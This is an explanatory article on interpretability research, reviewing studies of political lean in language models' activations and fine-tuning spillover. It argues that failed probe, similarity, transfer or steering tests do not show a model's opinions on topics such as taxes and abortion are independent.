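# Why failing to find a shared opinion direction in a language model does not show that none exists

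## What is a shared opinion direction, and what does a failed search report?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If a user asks a model whether the rich should pay more tax, its answer will often have a political lean, and its answer about abortion law may have one too. Researchers have found that this lean often shows up as a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, with left-leaning text towards one end of a line and right-leaning text towards the other. A shared opinion direction is a single direction that sorts text this way on several topics, such as taxes and abortion.

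In a failed search for a shared opinion direction, a direction that sorts tax texts well may sort abortion texts no better than chance. This does not show that the model's opinions on the two topics are independent. The model could connect them in some way other than a shared direction. A shared direction could also still exist, because any one search covers only a particular method, part of the model and collection of texts.

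### Activations, directions and the tools for finding them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes an activation for the token, a vector that runs to 4,096 numbers in a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The layers are linked by the residual stream, a running vector that each of them reads from and adds to. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, give the update rule, which in simplified form comes to

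new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention part has many "heads", which pull in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so a trace of lean that layer 10 writes can still be there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

To find a topic direction for taxes, a researcher collects left-leaning and right-leaning texts about taxes, runs them through the model and records the activation h at one layer, often for the last token of each text. With t for the tax direction and a for the abortion direction, the usual tools are these:

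| Tool | Formula or rule | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | t = mean of h over left texts − mean of h over right texts | A topic direction |
| Linear probe | Choose w and b so that w · h + b predicts the lean | A topic direction (w) and a score for new texts |
| Cosine similarity | (t · a) / (‖t‖ ‖a‖) | 1 if the directions agree, 0 at right angles, −1 if they are opposite |
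| Transfer test | Fit w on tax texts, then score abortion texts | An AUC: the chance that a random left text outscores a random right one (0.5 is guessing) |
| Steering | h′ = h + αt | A push towards one lean, with strength α |
| Ablation | h′ = h − (t · h) t, with t at length 1 | The activation without its component along t |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A network learns to rebuild h from a few active entries of a large dictionary | A list of active entries, called latents |

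### Whose lean does a direction track?

"Opinion" here means a stable tendency in a model's answers, whether or not the model believes anything. One could measure a model's opinion on taxes by asking the same question in many wordings, scoring each left-leaning answer +1 and each right-leaning answer −1, and averaging the scores.

How stable the tendency is depends on the range of prompts and languages tested. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, using 14 languages and 11 paraphrases of the surrounding prompt. The larger models leaned more towards the libertarian left. But every model's answers differed significantly between languages, and the smaller of the two Aya Expanse models landed in the authoritarian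 right quadrant when the questions were in Turkish. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that simple changes of prompt can often shift surface answers too. So a model's opinion on taxes is its opinion over a stated range of prompts, and a claim that its opinions on taxes and abortion are or are not related holds only for that range.

A direction that sorts texts by political lean usually measures the speaker's lean rather than the model's own opinions. To continue a conservative senator's speech well, a model must somehow represent that the speaker is conservative, whatever its own answers are. Many political probes pick up this representation. Kim and colleagues prompted three open models to write statements in the name of each of 552 US lawmakers, then trained probes to predict each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology based on voting records.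 For lawmakers outside the training set, predictions from the best single attention heads reached rank correlations of about 0.85 with the true scores. Without retraining, the probes also predicted the slant of news outlets that the models were imitating, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This is good evidence that the models represent a speaker's liberal or conservative lean. But the labels describe the lawmakers and outlets, not the answers a model gives when nobody tells it whom to imitate.

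The political lean of a model's internal representations can differ from the lean of its answers. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, ran 84 open-ended prompts through Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The assistant's activations fell almost entirely on the Republican side of a probe trained on congressional tweets, with a mean score of 0.169, yet by Tam's reading its text was balanced on every prompt. The score had little to do with policy, since about two thirds of it was a constant that came from the tweet collection behind the analysis, and most of the rest came from a latent that responds to formal, itemised prose. Tam also suggests that the left lean in other studies may partly reflect questionnaires that make the model either agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer.

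A model might sort texts about tax and abortion along one line because the people who wrote its training data tend to hold the two views together, while its own answers on the two topics follow unrelated habits from later training. Or its answers might move together even though it keeps the two kinds of text apart. A researcher reporting a failed search therefore needs to state from the start whether they looked for shared structure in the lean of texts or in the lean of the model's answers.

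### Four claims about sharing

"The model's leanings on taxes and abortion share structure" can mean at least four things. The list starts with the strongest claim about the activations at a single layer.

1. At one layer, one direction separates left from right on taxes and on abortion alike.
2. The two topics use a common subspace (a plane, say, or a space of ten dimensions) or a common nonlinear code.
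3. One variable earlier in the computation sets both leans, although later layers hold them in separate directions.
4. The topics have no activation variable for lean in common. They only run through some of the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that training on taxes spills over into answers on abortion.

A direction can separate left from right on several topics, as in Claim 1, without representing anything the topics share. Suppose left and right texts about taxes differ only along a direction t, those about abortion differ only along a direction a, and t and a are at right angles. The sum t + a then separates left from right on both topics, because t separates the tax texts and a separates the abortion texts. A probe trained on the pooled texts may return exactly that sum. Claim 1 is interesting only if a direction found on taxes also separates left from right on abortion,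 or if ablating one component weakens the lean on both topics.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) may have found an example of this in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. They divided 17 topics into four groups, including an economic group that contained taxes and a civil group that contained abortion, guns and voting rights. A probe trained on a single left–right axis was fairly accurate on new statements of the same kind but lost accuracy on statements from other sources, while separate probes for each group stayed accurate. The single probe may have combined several separate directions, or a real common direction may exist that the mixed training data blurred, and the result does not distinguish between these explanations.

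The best evidence for claim 1 comes from steering. When Kim and colleagues added their lawmaker directions back into the models, the text shifted as intended on all nine issues they tried, and the method was most reliable on abortion and one other issue. Most of the nine were social policy issues, and taxes were not among them, so a direction that covers abortion, immigration and same-sex marriage might still not cover economics.

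Claim 2 can be true even if no direction at a given layer sorts both topics, which would make claim 1 false there. The simplest case is a reversal of sign. Suppose left-leaning tax texts lie at +p and right-leaning ones at −p, while left-leaning abortion texts lie at −p and right-leaning ones at +p. Any direction that scores left above right on taxes will then score right above left on abortion, even though lean on both topics lies along the same line. Hu and colleagues report roughly this pattern at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, where their vectors for the economic left and the civil right had a similarity of 0.85. A nonlinear code can be even harder to find. If left texts on either topic have two coordinates of the same sign and right texts have two of opposite sign, the product of the coordinates sorts both topics, but the average left and right activations can be identical.

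Claim 3 can still be true for a different reason. The common part may lie in an earlier layer. Suppose z is +1 or −1 at layer 5, perhaps set by a cue about who is speaking. By layer 20, the model has copied z onto direction t when the text is about taxes (h = zt) and onto direction a when it is about abortion (h = za). If t and a are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0 and a probe trained on taxes does no better than chance on abortion, yet flipping z still reverses the model's lean on both topics.

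Prompts that assign a persona show how such a cause might appear in a model's answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that right-authoritarian persona cues moved answers in the intended direction in every model tested. Left-libertarian cues shifted social answers consistently but had mixed effects on economic answers among the smaller models. A common cause in the prompt does not prove that the model contains a single variable. The mixed results do illustrate, however, that one cause can act on both topics without moving them equally.

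Claim 4 needs no common lean variable, as a short calculation shows. Let the strength of a left-leaning answer be w · x, where x is the activations on a tax prompt and w is the weights that read them. One step of training towards a left answer on taxes changes w to w + ηx, where η is a small step size. On an abortion prompt with activations u, this changes the strength of the left answer by η(x · u). The change is nonzero if the two prompts have some ingredient in common, which may be neutral, such as a request for a view on policy. Before the training, no activation tracked lean on both topics, so a search of the untrained model would correctly have found no shared direction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how political stance spreads from one topic to others in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*.

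### What a null result reports

A null result is the outcome of a search or test that did not find the effect it was looking for. However it is worded, it means that method M, applied at site S to data D, did not find X. To conclude that no X exists, we must also assume that if X existed, it would take a form M can detect, it would be present at S, and the texts in D would bring it out. We must also assume that the search has high sensitivity, meaning that M would find X with high probability under those conditions.

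Whether a search finds a shared direction can depend on the method used. Hu and colleagues tried three methods of finding a lean direction on the same statements in Mistral 7B and took the best layer for each. Linear probes classified 95% of test statements correctly on average, and difference-of-means vectors classified 89%. The first principal component of the left–right differences, which is the direction along which they vary most, classified only 54%. A researcher who had used only this third method would have reported finding no lean direction, even though the other two methods found one in the same data.

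Four kinds of null result are common in the search for shared opinion structure. One is low cosine similarity between topic directions. In Llama 3 8B, the economic-left and civil-right vectors were close at layer 8 but had a similarity of −0.17 at layer 28, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the later layers disentangle the concepts. Their results show only that comparing first-principal-component vectors at layer 28, on statements that GPT-4o wrote from 970 news headlines, did not find the alignment that the same method had found in the same data at layer 8. Concluding that the topics share nothing would also require assuming that any shared structure must make the two vectors align, that it must do so at layer 28, and that the link at layer 8 has no influence on later layers. That conclusion is also doubtful because the team wrote its definitions to keep the four groups distinct and assumed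 from the outset that their activations would be distinct as well.

Failed transfer is usually reported as "the tax probe does not work on abortion". The actual result is that a probe trained on one set of tax texts, at one layer, scored a particular set of abortion texts with an AUC near 0.5. To conclude that the two topics share no opinion direction, one must also assume that a shared lean would appear in whatever part of the activation the tax probe picked up, and that the abortion texts differ from the tax texts only in topic, not also in length, source or style. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) reports a related case that compares tasks instead of topics. Steering along directions that predict lawmakers' ideology carried over well to detecting political bias and less well to simulating voters. Zhang infers that there are several partly separate structures,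 which may be right, but a simulated vote also depends on things other than ideology, and a single structure would also produce a weaker effect on a harder task.

The third kind of null result comes from dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. A researcher trains an autoencoder, looks for a latent that responds to left-leaning text on every topic, and finds separate latents for tax cuts and abortion rights. This shows that a dictionary of a certain size, trained on certain texts at a certain layer, has no single latent for general lean. To conclude that no shared direction exists, one must also assume that training would have favoured one general latent over several topical ones, and that the dictionary lost no relevant information. The second assumption is doubtful because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, the rebuilt activation holds strictly less information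 than the original. A general direction can also exist without a general latent. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found this for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, where the most readable of the heavily weighted latents were themed talking points.

Steering that affects only its own topic looks like the most persuasive of the four results, since it intervenes on the model rather than only measuring it. In this case, adding the tax direction at a middle layer moves tax answers, while abortion answers stay where they were. This shows only that adding αt at that layer and those strengths did not change the answers to those abortion prompts by an amount the scoring could detect. Concluding that no shared direction exists also requires assuming that abortion answers would have moved under this treatment if anything could move them. Testing that assumption requires a positive control,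 a case where the effect is known to exist, and the obvious one is steering abortion answers with the abortion direction.

The control, a vector built for the axis being tested, can fail. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) built separate vectors for social and economic bias. In English, vectors combined from several layers cut social bias by about half, measured by a count of loaded keywords, but the combined economic vectors cut economic bias by less than 5%. A vector from a single layer cut it by 30%. If the team had tried only combined vectors, economic answers would have seemed almost impossible to shift, even with a vector made for them. Their failure to respond to a social vector would then have been very weak evidence against a shared direction.

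Later layers can also weaken the effect of steering before it reaches the answer. When Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B to the right on a statement about taxing the rich, the most likely next words at the intermediate layers became negative. In the last two layers, they were replaced by "subject", probably the start of a reply that the question is subjective. Without steering, the model had tended to view the statement positively, so someone scoring only the reply would have recorded a shift from positive to neutral and missed the negative words at the intermediate layers. If the unsteered reply had been neutral, steering would have appeared to have no effect. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so even a clean null result with a working control provides no evidence about claim 4, that training the model on taxes would change its answers on abortion.

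## Does changing a model's opinion on one topic change its opinions on others?

Training a language model to answer questions on one political topic from the left or the right usually shifts its answers on other topics too. These answers often move toward the side it was trained on, but the effect is uneven, and some of it could come from training on almost anything. This spillover is the main evidence for claim 4, that the model uses some of the same weights for different political topics. Searching the model's activations cannot test that claim.

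### Training on one topic and testing on the rest

The experiments rely on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) published an early report of political spillover in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They built a dataset, IDEOINST, of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The team used another model to remove training questions that touched on more than one topic, since a gender question about women's pay, for example, would also have taught the model something about economics. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side, and asked the models questions on all six topics.

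GPT-4 labelled each new answer left, neutral or right. A model's score on a topic is the share of right answers minus the share of left ones, so it ranges from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). IDEOINST has no separate topic for taxes or abortion, and the closest topics are economy and gender. The table shows Llama 2's scores for that pair and for another pair with less tidy results. The scores are calculated from the shares that Chen and colleagues published.

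| Trained on → tested on | Original model | After left training | After right training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → economy | −0.66 | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Economy → gender | −0.78 | −0.94 | +0.08 |
| Guns → immigration | −0.02 | −0.76 | −0.02 |
| Immigration → guns | −0.06 | −0.57 | −0.25 |

Right-leaning training on gender moved Llama 2 from clearly left to clearly right on the economy. The same training moved GPT-3.5 even further on the economy, from −0.78 to +0.75. In Llama 2, training on the economy had a smaller effect on opinions about gender.

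The last two rows show that testing only one direction of training can mislead. Right-leaning training on guns did not change the immigration score, but left-leaning training moved it by 0.74. A researcher who ran only the right-leaning version would have reported a null result and might have called the two topics independent. Training on immigration moved the gun score to the left whichever side the answers took, though the right-trained model still ended up 0.31 to the right of the left-trained one. Without that comparison, the right-trained model's result would look like a reversal.

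It therefore helps to split each result into two parts. The average of the two shifts measures the effect of training regardless of side, and half the gap between the two trained models measures the effect of the side. For immigration and guns, the average shift is −0.35 and half the gap is 0.16. For gender and the economy, they are +0.49 and 0.76. The split is only rough, because a model that starts at −0.66 has far more room to move right than left.

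Chen and colleagues checked whether their models had merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. They gave the fine-tuned models the Political Compass questions, which people wrote, and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge the answers. Left-leaning training still moved Llama 2 by 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the training topic. Right-leaning training moved Llama 2 by 0.03 to 0.34 and GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89. The spillover therefore still appears with different questions and a different judge, but Llama 2's rightward shift is much weaker than the first row of the table suggests.

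The main test's prompt asked for an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology", so the scores measure which side a model takes when told to take one. Fine-tuning may have changed only this choice of side, which would affect answers to ordinary questions about taxes or abortion less strongly.

These results directly support claim 4, since training on one topic changed answers on another. They do not favour claim 4 over the other three claims. If a single direction, subspace or earlier variable determined the model's opinions on both topics, training on either topic could shift it and produce the same results.

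### Does any training loosen a model's answers?

Fine-tuning can change a model's political answers even when the training examples have no political content. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on just under 100 short exchanges each, in which the user asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states and the other to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative, because people usually associate the two regions with those politics.

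Both copies changed, but in much the same way. Terry asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions, including support for abortion and for spending taxpayers' money on social welfare. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained copies spread theirs over several numbers. Both copies rated the right to bear arms, usually a conservative cause, higher than the original did, but they also supported abortion, usually a liberal one. On gay marriage, where the original was almost certain to answer 9, both occasionally answered 1.

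Terry offers two explanations that need no link between political topics. The training may have taught the model to express opinions, which the original model tends to deny having. Or it may have made the model less coherent. When Terry asked the coastal copy why it had rated abortion 9 out of 9, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". With only one training run for each set of teams, the experiment cannot rule out that regional cues sometimes carry a partisan lean. It shows that answers on taxes and abortion can change together because training has made the model more willing to express opinions or less coherent, even if its leans on the two topics are unconnected.

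Training that makes a model's answers more random can also look like a change of lean. If a model gives left-leaning answers nine times out of ten, more randomness will raise its score towards zero, and a researcher may report a shift to the right. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested started well to the left, so this could account for some of their rightward shifts. It cannot account for the first row of the table, where the economy score rose to +0.59, because random answers would have brought it only to about zero. Left-leaning training on the same questions also pushed the score the other way, whereas more randomness should have moved both versions towards the middle.

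A model given the same amount of non-political training would be a better baseline than the untouched model. Chen and colleagues come close to this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on only Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions, which shifted the model to the left. They suspect that Alpaca contains some political material, which is plausible, but the shift also shows that a difference from the original model is not by itself evidence that training on one political topic changed opinions on others.

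A related problem affects *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026). Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on survey questions so that its answer probabilities would match the shares of Americans choosing each option. Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. The topics included gender, religion and a broad politics category that covered taxation, gun control and healthcare. Training on one topic improved the match on another in every pairing but one, and Jo concludes that the topics are probably not independent.

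Better calibration could explain much of this. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one option while people divide among several, any training on human answers will teach it to spread its probability more widely, which helps even on unrelated topics. In a separate experiment that mixed the topics together, Jo measured how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn the model's answers into the human ones. The average distance was 0.22 for the original model. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that controls how evenly the model spreads its probability on every question, reduced the distance to 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on unseen questions. Over half of the improvement was therefore possible without learning which opinions go together.

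The fine-tuned model also became less certain and less accurate on general-knowledge questions in almost all the subjects that Jo shows. Those questions involve no opinions, so the tendency to spread probability across answers seems to have carried over to multiple-choice questions in general. But the largest gains occurred between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions, which suggests that calibration does not explain the whole effect. To separate the two effects, one could adjust the temperature of the original model first and then measure how much each training topic adds. Even then, the study would provide little evidence about lean, because its target was the opinion of the whole public and not the left or right side of it.

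### Which opinions move together?

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested whether a partisan lean carries over from some topics to others. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated users' feedback about survey answers. For one copy, 90% of the users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. For the other, the proportions were reversed. Each user preferred whichever of the model's candidate answers had the most support in that user's party, and the training made preferred answers more likely. The team left an entire domain, such as economic policy and welfare, out of the training questions and then tested the two copies on that domain alone.

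The results depended on the model. The two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose different answers to 39.8% of questions in domains withheld from training, averaged over four domains. In all five training runs, the copy trained mostly by Democrats gave answers that were more popular with Democrats, and this gap between the copies was at least about two thirds as large as when training covered all the domains. Mistral 7B showed a stable partisan gap mainly on economic policy and welfare. The copies of GPT-OSS 20B often disagreed, but the political direction of their disagreements varied with the domain and the prompt.

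Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, since two training runs rarely end in exactly the same place. Törnberg and colleagues did not train any pairs on the same mix of users, so they cannot say how much. The consistent partisan direction in Qwen is firmer evidence, because chance would not favour the same side in every run. It supports claim 4 and controls for loosening, since both copies went through the same amount of training on the same questions.

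Mistral's results are most relevant to taxes and abortion. Feedback that left out economics still separated its two copies on economic questions, but feedback that left out culture, identity and immigration did not reliably separate them on those subjects. A single shared variable could still produce this result if it affected economic answers strongly and cultural answers weakly. The way Törnberg and colleagues divided the questions may also have contributed. In a related analysis, they sorted questions by keyword and counted any that matched both cultural and economic keywords as cultural. If they did the same here, the training without economics still contained some economics. They suggest that each model may have its own set of associations among issues, and that feedback may not move it along one ideological line.

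Models also hold mixed positions before anyone fine-tunes them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 43 models with US legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. They found that the models looked moderate on average because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Most earlier studies had described language models as moderate or slightly left of centre.

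People are inconsistent in a similar way. Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic research in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views, and most of the models were about as inconsistent as the median voter. Political scientists still disagree about whether most moderate voters hold centrist views on individual issues or combine strong views from both sides. Either way, an American voter's position on taxes only partly predicts their position on abortion. A model that learned its political associations from people would probably learn weak associations between topics, although people who write about politics may be more consistent than people who don't.

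It might seem that a model with mixed positions cannot have much shared structure. But a model's usual position on a topic and its response to a common influence are separate things. Suppose that one variable z affects both topics:

lean on taxes = b₁ + c₁z

lean on abortion = b₂ + c₂z

As in the table above, negative values lean left and positive values lean right. Let b₁ be −0.5, b₂ be +0.5, and both c₁ and c₂ be 1. When z is 0, the model leans left on taxes and right on abortion, so the two opinions look unrelated. Yet raising z to 0.3 moves both to the right by 0.3. Surveying the model's positions at one value of z gives only the sum b + cz for each topic, which isn't enough to separate b from c. A spillover experiment might reveal the c terms, because it changes the model's opinion on one topic and measures whether its other opinions move.

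Consistent positions across topics are equally weak evidence that a shared opinion direction exists. A model could lean left on taxes because of its training texts and on abortion because of instructions its developers gave later, with nothing connecting the two.

### Where in the model does the spillover happen?

Zhang and colleagues looked inside four models for the source of the spillover: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. They examined the neurons in the feed-forward parts of each model. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number for each token. For every IDEOINST topic, they fine-tuned one version of the model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers, then passed the same texts through both versions and compared the neurons. In simplified form, a neuron's score for a topic is

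score = √(average over answer tokens of (value in right version − value in left version)²).

The researchers kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores for each topic. They called the neurons on all six lists "general political neurons" and the rest of each list "topic-specific" neurons. The general neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons, or roughly 87% of each list, and the topic-specific neurons made up about 0.65% for each topic. If the lists had been unrelated, almost no neuron would have appeared on all six.

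Something other than politics may explain this large overlap. Subtracting one version from the other removes changes that both share, but not differences that arise because they trained on different texts. The score also doesn't adjust for how much a neuron normally varies. A neuron with large values will tend to show large differences after any pair of training runs, and could make all six lists for that reason alone. Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, near the output, where differences in wording might show up as strongly as differences in political lean. The study lacks a simple control, which would be to fine-tune two versions on opposite answers to a non-political question, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs, and see whether the same neurons score highest.

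The score also squares each difference, which discards its direction, so a neuron that rises with right-leaning answers on the economy and falls with right-leaning answers on gender counts as general. The "topic-specific" label is also broad. It covers every neuron missing from at least one of the six lists, so a neuron on five lists would count as specific to each of those five topics.

To test whether the neurons affect a model's answers, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They recorded the general neurons' values in a right-trained version of the model and inserted them into the original model as it answered the same prompts. The answers moved to the right on all topics. Patching the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic. The pattern held in all four models and is the best evidence in the study that the selected neurons encode political lean, since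 neurons that merely react to training would be unlikely to push answers to the right.

But the patching does not show that the topics share a direction, because the values that the team copied could differ from prompt to prompt. The general group contains roughly 20,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. One pattern across the group could push tax answers to the right while a different pattern pushed abortion answers to the right, and patching the whole group would then shift both topics. To find a shared direction, one would have to take a single pattern from tax prompts and show that it also shifts answers on abortion. The general group is also nearly seven times the size of each topic-specific group, which may help explain its broader effect. The team compared the patched model with the original and fine-tuned models, but not with one in which they had patched an equally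 large random group.

The last experiment did include a random control. The team again fine-tuned models on right-leaning answers, but froze the output weights of the general neurons. They measured spillover as the typical size of the change on the five topics outside the training set. For Llama 3.1 8B, spillover averaged 0.63 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.42 with the general neurons frozen. Freezing randomly chosen neurons instead gave 0.69, so the reduction depended on which neurons were frozen.

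Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as about 20%, which for Llama 3.1 8B matches the drop of 0.21 points on the scoring scale. Relative to its original level, spillover fell by about a third in that model and by between 35% and 40% in the other three. Most of the spillover remained, even though the training could no longer adjust the output weights of the neurons that supposedly control lean on every topic. Their measure also doesn't distinguish between answers that moved left and answers that moved right, so it may include some of the loosening that Terry observed.

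Freezing more neurons reduced spillover less. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on crime and guns, spillover was 0.85 with nothing frozen and 0.43 with the general neurons from the 5% lists frozen. With lists covering 25% of neurons, it rose back to 0.70. Any neuron on all six shorter lists is also on all six longer ones, so the second experiment froze every neuron the first did, plus others. The team attributes the result to longer lists separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. Alternatively, with so many neurons frozen, training may have produced the right-leaning answers by changing other neurons that also affected other topics. In that case, the spillover would not depend on any fixed set of neurons.

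The experiments give good support to claim 4 and some support to claim 2, because the same part of the network seems to affect lean on several topics. They do not test claim 1, because a probe trained on taxes could fail completely on abortion even in a model where all of these results held.

### Why spillover does not locate a shared direction

The contrast between left and right training rules out simple loosening, but weights used for both topics can produce that contrast without a shared opinion direction. In the calculation for claim 4, one step of training towards the left on taxes changes the strength of the left answer on abortion by η(x · u), and one step towards the right changes it by −η(x · u).

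Suppose the activations have three coordinates, which indicate whether the prompt asks for a political view, whether it is about taxes and whether it is about abortion. A tax prompt is then x = (1, 1, 0) and an abortion prompt is u = (1, 0, 1). One step of training on the tax prompt changes the tax answer by η(x · x) = 2η and the abortion answer by η(x · u) = η. The abortion answer moves half as far as the tax answer, in the same direction, although none of the coordinates represents a political lean. A model like this would reproduce the main pattern in Chen and colleagues' results.

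Training can also create a link between the topics. In the example, the new weights push answers on both topics towards the same side, and later layers may represent that push as a single direction. Finding a shared opinion direction in the fine-tuned model would therefore not show that the original model had one. Spillover and probe results can differ and both be correct, because spillover is evidence about how a model responds to training, while a probe gives evidence about what a particular version of the model represents.

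A lack of spillover doesn't show that the opinions are independent either. Under claim 3, a variable in an early layer sets the lean on both topics, and later layers turn it into separate tax and abortion directions. Fine-tuning on taxes might change only the later step, for instance by reversing how the early variable affects tax answers. Abortion answers would stay the same, and the experiment would miss the common cause. Training a model to lean both left on taxes and right on abortion would be more informative, because it would show how hard it is to make the two leans differ.

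## How can two topics share a direction and still fail a similarity or transfer test?

Researchers often call a model's opinions on taxes and abortion independent because the two topic directions have low cosine similarity or because a probe trained on tax texts fails on abortion texts. Either result can occur even if the model has a shared opinion direction. The estimated topic directions may mix the shared direction with other differences between left-wing and right-wing texts. The sample may have too few texts to estimate the topic directions well. The similarity measure may also give too much weight to parts of the activation that barely vary.

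The same problems have come up in the search for a "truth direction", which would separate true statements from false ones on any subject. Researchers have debated truth directions for longer than political ones, and at least one well-known failure to find a general truth direction turned out to have an explanation other than the absence of such a direction.

### Topic vectors can mix a shared direction with other differences

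Suppose that left and right texts about taxes differ in two ways. They differ along a shared direction g, and also along a direction s₁ that matters only for taxes, perhaps because left texts talk about inequality and right texts about growth. Texts about abortion differ along g too, and along a direction s₂ of their own. If g, s₁ and s₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, the topic vectors are

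tax vector = a·g + b·s₁

abortion vector = a·g + b·s₂

where the numbers a and b are the sizes of the shared and separate parts. The vectors overlap only in g, which contributes a² to their dot product, and each has a squared length of a² + b². Their cosine similarity is therefore a²/(a² + b²). With a = 1 and b = 3 it is 0.10, which is easy to mistake for no relationship at all.

A similar calculation predicts the transfer test. Let D be the average activation for left texts on abortion minus the average for right texts, and suppose that individual texts vary around those averages with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A probe with direction w then has

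AUC = Φ(‖D‖ cos(w, D) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a w of length 1, the top of the fraction is the gap between the average left and right scores. The bottom is the typical variation in the difference between one random left score and one random right score.

With σ = 1, the tax vector in the example has an AUC of 0.99 on tax texts and 0.59 on abortion texts. With 50 left and 50 right abortion texts, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.06, so a researcher could easily mistake 0.59 for a failure to transfer. Yet the shared direction g alone would reach an AUC of 0.76 on both topics.

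This kind of mixing explains a null result about truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of reading from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work. Both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. One was a classifier that its developers had trained only on affirmative statements, and it did not generalise to statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

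Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They collected true and false statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and made a negated version of each. They then modelled the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

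A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore learns t_G + t_P, while negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine similarity of these two mixtures is

(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

which is 0 when the parts have equal length. Someone who compared only the two mixtures would see vectors at right angles and a transfer test at chance, even though both kinds of statement share t_G completely.

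Training on both kinds of statement separates t_G from t_P, because t_P cancels out in the average. In Llama 3 8B, the t_G that Bürger and colleagues found this way separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Their classifier also worked on new topics, averaging 94% accuracy when they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each topic in turn. Truth also had topic-specific parts. After they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics.

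So Levinstein and Herrmann were right that the classifier did not track truth in general, but their result did not show that the model had no general truth direction. The discovery of t_G does not address their conceptual reasons for doubting such methods.

If the polarity part is longer than the general part, transfer falls below chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured this in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts. An AUC of 0.079 is strong evidence of a relationship, because reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.921. Chance performance is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the two kinds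 of statement have nothing in common or that the shared and opposing parts cancel.

The extraction method also affects which direction is found. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs and took the direction along which the true–false differences were largest, that direction closely matched the polarity direction (0.959) and barely matched the general one (0.157). Averaging the differences cancels the polarity part, but this method returns whichever part is longer. That may be one reason the first principal component did so badly when Hu and colleagues compared methods for finding a political direction.

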